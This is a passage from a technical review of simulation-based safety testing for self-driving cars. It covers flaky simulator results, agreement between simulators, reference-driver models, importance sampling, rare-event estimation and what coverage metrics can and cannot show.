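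In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, two runs already differed within the first three sets of sensor data, so the main cause of the differences seems to be how CARLA sets up the scene. Small differences then grow. In one run of a cut-in scenario, the neighbouring car sped past the ego vehicle before moving across, and the crash was severe. In another run, it stayed slightly further back, and the ego vehicle recovered from a milder collision.

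Developers can imitate the variation in real traffic by adding sensor noise or giving simulated drivers different habits. But some variation in a simulator comes from rounding errors or the order in which the computer finishes its tasks. If a car crashes in 30% of runs for these reasons, that figure does not estimate how often it would crash on the road.

### How many reruns are enough?

If a scenario ends in a crash with probability p, the share of crashes in n runs has a 95% margin of error of about

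w = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin w is widest when the true rate p is one half, where the formula gives n ≈ 0.96/w². Estimating such a rate takes about 24 runs for a margin of 20 percentage points, 96 for 10 points and 384 for 5. At 5.6 minutes a run, the average in the Pylot set-up, 96 runs take about nine hours. Five crashes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate between 19% and 81%.

Comparing two versions of the software takes even more runs. If an update lowers the crash rate in a scenario from 50% to 40%, a developer needs about 385 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

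Discovering that a scenario is flaky takes far fewer runs. If it crashes half the time, the chance that ten runs all end the same way is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or 0.2%. But a scenario that crashes in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of passing ten times in a row. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky, so that testers can focus their reruns on the tests that need them.

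Testers can also expect many failures not to recur on the first rerun. If a search runs 1,000 scenarios once each, and every scenario has a 5% chance of a crash, it will find about 50 failures, and only two or three of them will crash again. The others were not false alarms, because those scenarios still have a 5% chance of a crash, which would be a serious problem if the real car had the same risk.

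### Agreement between simulators

Rerunning a scenario in the same simulator can repeat that simulator's mistake, so a second simulator is a better check. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) builds this check into the search. Its tool, MultiSim, runs every candidate road in two simulators. It favours roads on which the car strays far from the lane centre, by a similar distance in both simulators, and roads that differ from those already tried.

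They tested three lane-keeping networks in BeamNG and two simpler simulators, Udacity and Donkey. A run failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from the lane centre. After each search, they reran a sample of the failures five times each in the third simulator, which the search had not used. They counted a failure as valid only if it recurred all five times.

On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator and 65% for an older method that searches in two simulators separately and then swaps the results. However, the comparison favours MultiSim because its failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more to count as valid, while those from a single simulator had to recur in two more.

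The number of valid failures found in the same amount of time is a fairer measure. For one of the three networks, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as searching in the best pair of simulators. The choice of pair also matters a lot. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of failures were valid for one network, 98% for another and only 25% for the third.

The five-out-of-five rule also rejects real failures that happen only some of the time. A scenario that fails on half its runs has a 3% chance of failing five times in a row, and one that fails on 90% of its runs has a 59% chance.

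A failure that appears in two simulators is more likely to be real, because unrelated programs rarely make the same mistake. Suppose each simulator wrongly reports a failure in 10% of harmless scenarios. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of them. But if half of each simulator's errors come from a shared flaw, both are wrong in just over 5%, and rerunning the scenarios will not reduce that figure.

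The simulators in this experiment could plausibly share flaws. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat cars as rigid bodies. All three simulators showed the same simple scenery, an asphalt road on green grass in sunshine. A network that misreads artificial asphalt could fail in all three and still steer well on a real road.

### Combining cheap and detailed simulation

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between simulators to save computing time. It pairs a detailed simulator, CARLA or BeamNG, with a faster one that gives the driving system the exact positions of other road users and simplifies the car's motion. The faster simulators ran at 1.8 to 4 times the speed of the detailed ones.

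They ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator to see how often the verdicts matched. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a compact version of Autoware, and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner. But nearly all of this agreement was on passes. Only 1.7% of scenarios ended in failure in both simulators. For both driving systems, at most about a quarter of the failures in one simulator recurred in the other.

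SimFusion trains a classifier on these paired runs to predict whether the two simulators will agree on a new scenario. If the predicted probability is above 80%, SimFusion uses the faster, less detailed simulator, and otherwise it uses the detailed one. The researchers then used the detailed simulator to confirm every failure found in the faster one. The table gives the average number of confirmed failures in six searches. The surrogate column is for a search that replaces some detailed simulations with a surrogate model's predictions.

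| Test | Cheap only | Detailed only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crossing | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Autoware Mini, cut-in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| FrenetiX, motorway lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

Averaged over the three tests, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. When the researchers picked the simulator at random instead of using the classifier, they found fewer failures, so the classifier contributes to the gain.

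The passes are less reliable. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simpler simulator and ran them in the detailed one, 20% failed in the pedestrian test and 16% failed with FrenetiX. A developer can use SimFusion to collect failures quickly but should not treat its passes as evidence of safety. A "confirmed" failure is also only one that occurred in CARLA or BeamNG, where Amini and colleagues found so many flaky tests.

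### Sensors, tyres and other drivers

Practitioners at several companies, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), said that simulators have trouble reproducing reflections, shadows and the behaviour of sensors. One added that a driving model may behave differently after engineers convert it to run on the car's computer. The converted model may therefore lack failures found in the development version, or have new ones.

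To find out whether sensor data caused a crash, a tester can repeat the run and give the driving system the exact positions of all objects. If the crash still happens, the sensor data probably didn't cause it. If it doesn't, either the perception software has a real weakness or the simulated data are wrong, as when a world model produces artefacts. To tell which, the tester needs recordings from the real sensor in similar conditions.

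The simulated car's motion can be wrong too. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a simulated and a real car performing a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins around and drives off forwards. The real car used at most 0.51 of the friction available to its tyres, while the simulated car used 10.4 times the available friction. The simulated car also turned at up to 208 degrees per second, compared with 40 for the real car. The study reports that the researchers found the defect only by comparing the two cars, although a check against the friction limit should have exposed the impossible force without a real drive.

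The same check works for other road users. A car changing lanes moves about 3.5 metres sideways. If it speeds up sideways for the first half of the manoeuvre and slows its sideways motion for the second, it needs a sideways acceleration of 4 × 3.5/t², where t is the duration in seconds. A 3-second lane change needs 1.6 metres per second squared, which is easy. A 1-second change needs 14, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. A 1.5-second change needs 6.2, which is possible on dry asphalt, but few drivers would attempt it. The tester can't rule out this last case from physics alone, so they also need data on how people drive.

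### From the simulator to a test track

The most direct check is to repeat a simulated failure with a real car. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues used lidar scans and photographs to build a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In their scenario, a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before hesitating and for how long. The researchers then repeated representative safe and unsafe cases on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

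In eight track runs of two cases that had been unsafe in simulation, the car behaved unsafely five times (62.5%) and hit the dummy once. In cases that had been safe in simulation, 93.3% of the track runs were also safe. Unsafe behaviour on the track was therefore about nine times as common in the cases that had been unsafe in simulation.

This is good evidence that the simulator could pick out dangerous versions of this scenario, but weak evidence of how often simulated failures recur in general. With eight runs, the 95% interval for the recurrence rate is 24% to 91%, and because the runs covered only two cases, they are less informative than runs of eight different cases would be. The three safe runs do not prove that the simulated failures were false, since the car may fail only some of the time. The site also limits speeds to below 30 miles per hour, so the result may not carry over to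 a motorway cut-in.

Fremont and colleagues also compared how the car and the pedestrian moved in the simulator and on the track. The paths looked similar, but measures such as the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian differed. Repeated simulations of the same case also differed, but by less.

A tester can't assume that a simulator with more realistic images or physics will predict track results better. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, and 94% reported some measurement or validation. But only 61 used measures from more than one of four areas: sensors and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. So it is often unclear whether a difference in one area, such as the look of the road markings, would change whether the car passes a test.

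In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) give an example of formal reasoning about how well simulated and real results match. They describe it as a first step towards safety claims based on simulation.

### Would a careful human have crashed too?

A simulated crash could happen the same way on the road and still reveal little about the driving system, because no reasonable driver would have avoided it. To identify such crashes, testers can replace the driving system with a reference-driver model, a simulated human with a stated reaction time, braking strength and degree of caution, and run the scenario again. If the model avoids the crash, the driving system did worse than a careful human would have. This is a more realistic standard than whether the crash was physically avoidable.

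Waymo presented a virtual human driver called ReD in June 2026. *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, 2026) reports that the company likened it to a crash dummy for behaviour. A reference driver stands in for a person's decisions before an impact, as a crash dummy does for their body during one.

The result depends heavily on how the model drives. In the earlier example, a pedestrian appeared 11 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second. The car reacted in half a second and hit the pedestrian at 5.3 metres per second. The table shows four possible reference drivers in the same situation, all braking at 6 metres per second squared. Two of them have already slowed down because a parked van hides the pavement.

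| Reference driver | Speed when she appears (m/s) | Reaction time (s) | Distance needed (m) | Result at 11 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps speed | 10 | 1.0 | 18.3 | Hits her at 9.4 m/s |
| Keeps speed, reacts faster | 10 | 0.75 | 15.8 | Hits her at 7.6 m/s |
| Slows down beforehand | 6 | 1.0 | 9.0 | Stops in time |
| Slows down beforehand, reacts late | 6 | 1.5 | 12.0 | Hits her at 3.5 m/s |

The driving system did well compared with the first two drivers, so a tester who used only those two might discard the crash as unavoidable. The third driver takes twice as long to react as the driving system but still stops in time, which suggests that the system was going too fast when it passed the van. The fourth driver also hits the pedestrian, but at a lower speed than the system did, a difference the tester would miss by recording only whether each driver crashed.

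Critics can therefore object that whoever chooses the reference driver's reaction time and caution also decides which crashes count as failures. The objection is stronger when the developer of the driving system also builds the reference driver, because fewer of the system's crashes count as failures if the reference driver reacts slightly more slowly. A human standard may also be too lenient for a car with lidar, which can detect a pedestrian in the dark before a person would.

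Developers can answer part of the objection with recordings of real drivers, which show how quickly people brake and how much they slow down beside parked vans. The recordings can't settle whether "careful" should mean an average driver, an unusually good one or one who is never distracted. Developers could publish the model's settings and report how many crashes each of several versions would avoid, so outsiders can see how much the choice matters. Crashes that every version avoids are the ones to fix first, since they count as failures under all of these definitions.

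## How likely on the road are the failures that a search finds?

A simulated failure can be valid and avoidable but still depend on a combination of events that hardly ever occurs. In the cut-in example, the driving system fails in about 17% of the combinations of gap and closing speed. It would fail in about 17% of real cut-ins if every combination were equally common, but most drivers leave a larger gap or cut in at a similar speed. If one real cut-in in 10,000 falls in the failure region, the system fails in 0.01% of real cut-ins.

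The exposure distribution describes how likely each scenario is in real driving. A search deliberately departs from it, because nearly every run would otherwise be uneventful. ScenePilot's high collision rate, for example, depended on the search as much as on the car. Developers can relate such results to real driving by directing the search toward probable failures, or by weighting each failure by its probability in real traffic.

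### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that some failure is almost always possible, since an oncoming car, for example, can swerve into the ego vehicle's lane at the last moment. They applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, to find the most likely near-collisions.

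The method needs a probability model of the disturbances, which are the random influences on a run, such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's changes of speed. At each time step, a reinforcement-learning program chooses a disturbance x in the current situation s and receives a reward:

- a fixed bonus R_E if the run ends in a failure;
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d measures how far it was from one;
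- log p(x | s) at every earlier step.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the run with the highest total reward is the most probable failure, provided the bonus is large enough. For example, a pedestrian might end up in front of the car through three slightly unusual steps, each with a probability of 0.1, whose logarithms add up to −6.9. She might also get there through two ordinary steps, each with a probability of 0.5, and a sudden leap with a probability of one in a million, for a total of −15.2. Both runs earn the bonus, so the program learns to choose the three unusual steps.

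In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) tried the method on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The program controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of them. The researchers replaced the logarithm of the probability with a penalty that grows with a disturbance's distance from the average, so a run with no unusual disturbances would score zero.

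In two of the three scenarios, the best runs scored −62 and −52, and the pedestrian was to blame because she moved towards the car. In the third, the best run scored −1.7. The pedestrian kept walking, and the car hit her because it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped onto the road. This was the only failure that engineers could learn from, and it was also by far the most probable, given where she started. But the researchers chose her starting position, so the score does not include the chance of a pedestrian being there at that moment.

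A probable collision may not be the car's fault, and the search may keep finding the same one. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report both problems in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They added knowledge about driving to the reward, which led the search to a wider range of failures. Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for probable failures that occur in only one. A developer could use it to check whether a software update has introduced new faults.

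Even a perfect search for the most likely failure does not produce a failure rate. Suppose that failure has a probability of one in 100 million, and 10,000 other failures each have a probability of one in a billion. Together, the others have a probability of one in 100,000, about 1,000 times that of the most likely failure.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the total. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real driving and q(x) its probability in the search. The failure indicator I(x) is 1 if the driving system fails in x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability in real driving is then

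Σ p(x) I(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × I(x)

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from the search. A tester can therefore run n scenarios from q, multiply each failure by its weight p(x)/q(x), and take the mean:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

If the search makes a scenario 1,000 times as common as it is on the road, each failure in that scenario counts as a thousandth of a failure. For continuous parameters such as speed, p and q are probability densities, and an integral replaces the sum.

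Suppose the true failure probability is one in a million, half the searched runs fail, and each failure has a weight of 2 in a million. In 1,000 runs, about 500 fail, and the estimate is

500 × 0.000002 / 1,000 = 0.000001

Each run contributes either zero or 2 in a million with equal probability, so the standard deviation of a single run is 1 in a million. Dividing by √1,000 gives a standard error of 0.032 in a million, or about 3% of the estimate.

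Plain simulation draws scenarios directly from p. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the number of runs this requires as about 1/(qε²), where q is the failure probability and ε is the relative error. For a probability of one in a million and an error of about 3%, that is roughly a billion runs. Importance sampling gives the same precision with a millionth of the work.

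In theory, a search could give the exact failure probability in a single run if it drew only failures, in proportion to their probability on the road. Every run would then fail with the same weight, equal to the failure probability. But a tester would need to know that probability already to build such a search.

Real weights also vary, especially in long scenarios. A run's weight is the product of the ratios p/q for all its random decisions. If 100 decisions each have a ratio between 0.9 and 1.1, the weight can be anywhere from about 0.00003 to about 14,000, and a few runs with huge weights may dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng cite this inefficiency as a reason many methods handle only short scenes with a few road users.

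The tester also has to know q, the probability of drawing each scenario. A fuzzer such as DriveFuzz builds each scenario on earlier results, so this probability has no simple formula. The tester can still use the failures the fuzzer finds to decide where to concentrate a separate set of weighted runs.

### A failure type that the search never samples

Now suppose the driving system also fails in a second way, with a probability of 4 in a million, and the search never generates the scenarios that trigger it. The true failure probability is now 5 in a million, but the 1,000 runs still contain about 500 failures of the first type, so the estimate stays at 1 in a million with a reported error of 3%.

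| | First failure type | Second failure type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability (per million) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Failures in 1,000 searched runs | about 500 | 0 | about 500 |
| Estimate (per million) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The 95% interval runs from about 0.94 to 1.06 in a million, but the true figure is five times as high. More runs make the result more misleading, because they shrink the reported error without moving the estimate. With 100,000 runs, the reported error would be 0.3%.

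The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if q(x) is above zero for every failure that can happen on the road. An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in every individual campaign. If the search generated the second failure type in one run in a million, each such failure would have a weight of 4. About 999 of every 1,000 campaigns of 1,000 runs would miss it and report about 1 in a million, and the remaining campaign would report about 4,000 in a million. The average over all campaigns would still be correct.

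Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that a sampler that misses a failure region can underestimate the probability of failure while appearing accurate. They reproduced this in a two-dimensional test problem with two failure regions. A sampler that found only one region underestimated the probability by about 50%, although its estimated relative error was usually below 5%. A sampler that could represent both regions came close to the true value.

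*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes one remedy, which is to build q as a mixture with a component centred on the most likely failure in each dangerous region. This works if the tester knows where the regions are. Another remedy is to draw some runs from ordinary traffic. If a tenth of all runs come from ordinary traffic, no weight can exceed 10, but the second failure type in the example would still appear only once in about 2.5 million runs.

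Arief and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound on the probability of failure. In the basic form of their method, a scenario counts as a failure unless the car has passed one at least as extreme in every parameter. They then use a neural network to smooth the edge of the safe region. In a simulated test with one car following another, they estimate that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, can show whether the crash probability is below one in 100 million. Plain simulation would take 3.7 months.

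The guarantee applies only if making a parameter more extreme never turns a failure into a pass. The right turn from the AutoFuzz study violates this condition, because the ego vehicle hits the pedestrian only when the car in front starts at an intermediate speed. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover such cases.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches rare failures in stages. A tester might first run 1,000 ordinary scenarios and keep the 10% in which the ego vehicle came closest to another car. The method copies these runs, varies them at random according to the traffic model, and keeps only variants that come at least as close. It then shortens the cutoff distance and repeats the process. If 10% of runs pass each of six stages and the last stage is a collision, the collision probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

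This takes about 6,000 runs. If the runs within each stage were independent, the relative error would be about √(6 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or 23%. Plain simulation would need about 18 million runs to reach the same error. In practice, the copies resemble one another, so the error is larger than 23%.

Splitting needs no weights, but it can also miss a failure type. If a failure begins with a harmless-looking scene, the early stages may discard every run that could have led to it. In the two-region problem, splitting underestimated the probability by 30% to 40%.

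### From highway simulations to a real car

O'Kelly and colleagues applied importance sampling to a complete driving system in 2018. They simulated about 2 kilometres of Interstate 80 in California with five other cars, and trained neural networks to imitate drivers filmed on that road. The search varied about 500 numbers, which set the cars' starting positions and speeds and the networks' parameters.

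O'Kelly and colleagues chose q with the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of scenarios, shifts the search towards the most dangerous ones and repeats. In the resulting scenarios, other cars boxed in the ego vehicle, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster. Events counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a set limit, and the search produced 2 to 20 times as many of them as plain simulation. Because the simulator also ran faster than real time, they estimated the speedup over road testing at 10 to 300 times the number of processors.

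The gain in precision was smaller in some cases. For a limit of 0.14 seconds, 100,000 runs generated by the search gave an estimate of 20 ± 9 in a million, while the same number of plain runs gave 20 ± 14. For a limit of 0.19 seconds, the search gave 1.08 in a thousand, compared with 1.33 in a thousand from 1.3 million plain runs. This gap is about 2.5 standard errors and could be due to chance or to dangerous events that the search seldom generated.

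Later work tried to handle longer drives. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extended the cross-entropy method to sequences of decisions. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) let the surrounding cars drive naturally most of the time and made them act dangerously only at selected moments. While a car drives naturally, p and q are equal and the ratio is 1, so the weights vary much less.

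*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to choose those moments. To get around the curse of rarity, the method removes the harmless moments from the training data, 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment, and links the critical ones directly. A network trained on the critical steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the steps made no progress.

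The table compares the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The real car was a Lincoln running Autoware on two test tracks, with simulated traffic added to what it perceived.

| Test | Plain testing | Dense reinforcement learning | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
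| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the 400-metre highway, the simulated car crashed in 3,210 of every million tests with the trained traffic, compared with 0.158 of every million with natural traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent, but the number of tests needed fell only by a factor of 2,100, to 91,000. If all the crashes had carried the same weight, about 9,400 tests would have been enough.

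The highway result is convincing because Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million plain tests for comparison. After weighting, the search's rates for each crash type matched those from the plain tests within the experiment's precision, as did its distribution of crash speeds. If the search had missed a major type of failure, the two sets of results would have differed.

Nobody could run 25 million plain tests with a real car, so the track results could not be checked that way. By the rule of three, 117 tests can miss a type of crash that occurs in up to about 2.6% of the searched tests, and a missed crash could have carried a large weight.

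Feng and colleagues also saw a search cause crashes more and more often during training, but its final estimate of the crash rate was too low. This happened when the network learned only from scenarios it had chosen itself. They avoided the underestimate by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy.

Two driving systems may fail in different situations, so traffic trained against one may work less well for testing another. Feng and colleagues found that their trained traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second simulated car, again about 1,000 times faster. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends dense learning by adapting the traffic to the vehicle being tested.

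### Checking a generator against 707 million simulations

The only direct way to find out which failures a search misses is to collect failures without the search. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues did this in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), using a simulated junction where the ego vehicle meets one other car. The ego vehicle measures the other car's position and speed 23 times, with random errors each time, and some sequences of errors cause a crash.

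They first ran plain simulations for three weeks on a computer cluster. When the other car came from the south, on the same road as the ego vehicle, 707.2 million runs produced 1,028 failures, or about one in 688,000. With that many failures, the standard error is about 3% of the estimated rate.

They then trained a diffusion model to generate sequences of measurement errors that lead to a crash. In each round, the model generates a batch of sequences, the simulator runs them, and the model trains on those that brought the cars closest together, with a stricter cutoff each time. Training for the southern scenario took about 16 hours on one graphics processor, after which 21% of the generated runs ended in a crash.

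Wang and colleagues compared the generated failures with the reference set using two measures, both based on a neighbourhood around each reference failure. Coverage is the share of neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated failure. Density is the average number of neighbourhoods that a generated failure falls into, so it is high when the generated failures resemble common ones. If 80% of real failures were rear-end crashes and a generator produced only those, its density could be high, but its coverage would be at most about 80%.

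| Other car comes from | Plain runs | Failures | Generated runs that failed | Density | Coverage | Coverage, cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707.2 million | 1,028 | 21.3% | 0.90 | 80% | no failures found |
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 0.5% | 0.96 | 90% | 48% |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 0.9% | 0.87 | 43% | 24% |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 1.6% | 0.89 | 78% | 38% |

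The diffusion model covered more of the failures than the cross-entropy method in every scenario. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy method's assumption that failures follow a normal distribution, which forms a single cluster. In the south, where the failures were widely scattered, the cross-entropy method found none.

The western result matters most to anyone planning to use such a generator. Density there was almost as high as in the south, so the generated failures looked realistic, but more than half of the reference failures had no generated failure nearby. Without the 50 million plain runs, a developer would have had no reason to suspect this. A developer who already has such a reference set hardly needs the generator to estimate the failure rate, though it can still produce new examples quickly.

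The study measures how closely the generated failures match real ones and does not use them to calculate a failure probability. Estimating that probability by importance sampling would require q(x), the model's probability density, for each sequence. This density is hard to calculate for a diffusion model because many chains of denoising steps can lead to the same sequence.

In a follow-up, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) first tried to train one model for all four directions. Failures from the north were about 500 times as common as those from the south and soon dominated the training data, so the model overlooked the other directions. They solved this by training four separate models, which they could do because they knew in advance that there were four types of scenario, but developers have no such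 list for a city.

### When the traffic model is wrong

All these methods assume that the exposure distribution, p(x), is correct. In importance sampling, p(x) appears in every weight, so if the traffic model makes a dangerous cut-in five times too rare, that cut-in contributes five times too little to the estimate. The reported error doesn't include this mistake because it measures only the variation between runs.

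A small error in a probability model can greatly change the estimated probability of a rare event. Under a normal distribution, the chance that a value lies more than 4.75 standard deviations above the average is about one in a million. If the real standard deviation is 10% larger than the model assumes, the same threshold is only 4.32 standard deviations above the average, and the chance of exceeding it is about 8 in a million, a much larger discrepancy than a 3% sampling error.

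O'Kelly and colleagues state that their probability is meaningful only if the traffic distribution can be estimated from data. They took the drivers' behaviour from recordings but chose the distribution of starting speeds themselves, between 10 and 20 metres per second. No run starts with a car approaching at 30 metres per second, so the estimate leaves out any failure that requires one. In the junction study, Wang and colleagues set the sensor noise to produce a reasonable number of failures, so the one-in-688,000 rate does not describe any real sensor.

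Feng and colleagues based their simulated traffic on large collections of naturalistic driving data, which is a better foundation. They estimated 0.158 crashes per million 400-metre tests, or about 0.64 per million miles, a third of the 1.9 they give for average American drivers. But the human figure covers all kinds of roads, while the simulated car drove on a two-lane highway in traffic that varied only in how the other vehicles moved. They call their estimates unbiased in the sense that they agree on average with those from simulated natural traffic, so any error in that traffic affects both.

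The curse of rarity affects the traffic model too, because recordings contain too few dangerous manoeuvres to show how common each one is. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* that simulated traffic must reproduce the frequencies of safety-critical events as well as realistic individual manoeuvres. Their model learns from recorded vehicle paths and has extra components that refine how it generates dangerous situations. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead takes test cases from the largest naturalistic driving study, chosen to represent ordinary driving and cover high-risk cases.

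Part of the uncertainty can be measured on the road. Betschinske and colleagues describe how a developer can split a failure rate into two factors:

failures per mile = triggering situations per mile × probability of failure in such a situation

Recordings can supply the number of situations per mile, and simulation or track tests can supply the probability of failure in each situation. Suppose the upper limits are 2 cut-ins per 100 miles and 3 failures per million cut-ins, each at 97.5% confidence. Multiplying them gives a failure rate below 6 per 100 million miles, with at least 95% confidence. This calculation covers only the situations on the developer's list, and it holds only if the simulated cut-ins have the same mix of gaps and speeds as the real ones. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing and concluded that none can fully replace it.

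The driving system itself can change how often it encounters each situation. A cautious car that leaves a large gap in front may face more cut-ins than a human driver would, so recordings of human drivers may not represent the traffic around a robotaxi.

Developers can check how much their result depends on the traffic model, often without running new simulations. The outcomes of the searched runs stay the same, so they only have to recalculate the weights with a different p(x). If plausible traffic models give failure probabilities between 1 and 8 in a million, that range represents the uncertainty better than an estimate of 1 in a million with an error of 3%. Recalculation cannot reveal a failure that the search never generated, and it becomes unreliable if scenarios that the search seldom tried are common under the new model.

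## What does a coverage figure show, and what can it not show?

A search can miss a whole type of failure without any sign in the results. Developers therefore also record which conditions they have tested, and often reduce the record to a single figure such as "95% coverage". Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions or behaviours that the tests have exercised. The figure depends equally on the tests and the set, and the developer usually chooses both.

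### A share of what?

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) adopts two requirements from earlier work on testing robots: a coverage metric must be a percentage, and testers must be able to reach 100% in practice. Miles driven and scenarios run don't qualify, because a percentage needs a total and both can grow without limit. The number of failures found doesn't qualify either, because nobody knows how many there are in total.

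| Type of coverage | Denominator | What 100% leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter cells | All combinations of value ranges | Whether the car passes everywhere in each cell |
| Pairs or triples | All combinations of values for any two or three parameters | Failures that need more values together |
| ODD conditions | Listed weather, road and traffic conditions | Conditions missing from the list |
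| Behaviours | Listed manoeuvres or conflicts | Behaviour that nobody listed |
| Traffic patterns | Vehicles in recorded scenes, compared with standard patterns | Speeds and distances within a pattern |
| Neuron activations | Neurons in the network, or ranges of their output | Whether the car drove correctly |

Developers can also count how many written requirements their tests cover. A review of 26 publications, *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), found that 12 used requirements coverage, 8 used scenario coverage and 6 used situation coverage.

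A parameter cell can count as covered even if the car fails in much of it. In the cut-in example, dividing the gaps from 5 to 60 metres into ten equal ranges gives a cell from 16 to 21.5 metres. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, one successful run with a 20-metre gap marks that cell as covered, although the car crashes at every gap below 18.3 metres. If outcomes vary from run to run, it takes 59 runs without a failure at 20 metres to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate there is below 5%.

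For ODD conditions, de Gelder and colleagues count how many recorded scenarios of each category carry each of a list of tags. If a cell is one combination of category and tag, N is the number of scenarios in it and n is the number required, then

coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of cells)

They applied this to more than 40,000 kilometres of driving that drones had filmed over German motorways. Combining ten scenario categories, such as a cut-in, with 18 tags, such as a truck nearby, gave 180 cells. Every cell held at least ten scenarios, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. Requiring 100 scenarios per cell lowers it to about 97%, because nine cells fall short. The emptiest cell held 12 scenarios, in which the ego vehicle changed lanes ahead of another vehicle while a vehicle nearby moved to the right. Two vehicles changing lanes at once is an obvious case to test, but the shortage of examples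 hardly affects the coverage figure.

The choice of categories affects the coverage figure even more than n does. De Gelder and colleagues also found that about 75% of the recorded time belonged to at least one category. Adding a single category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", raised this to 100% without any new data. They point out that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also give 100%.

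Behaviour coverage has the same weakness unless its list of behaviours comes from an independent source. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from a large American study of everyday driving, which sorted conflicts into 95 types, such as turning across another car's path. People label a small set of recordings, a vision-language model learns from those labels and labels many more, and a small network learns from the model. This reduces the labelling people must do, but the network can inherit the model's mistakes, as Yildiz and colleagues acknowledge. The list also describes human drivers' conflicts and was not designed for mistakes that hardly any human would make, such as PlanT 2.0's wide swerve around a mailbox that was not blocking the road.

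A graph can describe traffic without a separate category for every arrangement of cars. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, draw each road user as a node and connect two nodes if one vehicle follows the other, or if they drive side by side or in opposite directions. For example, two cars in one lane and a third in the next lane make a graph with three nodes and two connections. Small patterns like this are defined by hand, and an algorithm searches larger scenes for them and calculates the share of nodes they cover. Uncovered nodes show where the patterns are incomplete. But a car 5 metres behind another can match the same pattern as a car 90 metres behind, although only the first is in danger.

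### Pairs, triples and missing parameters

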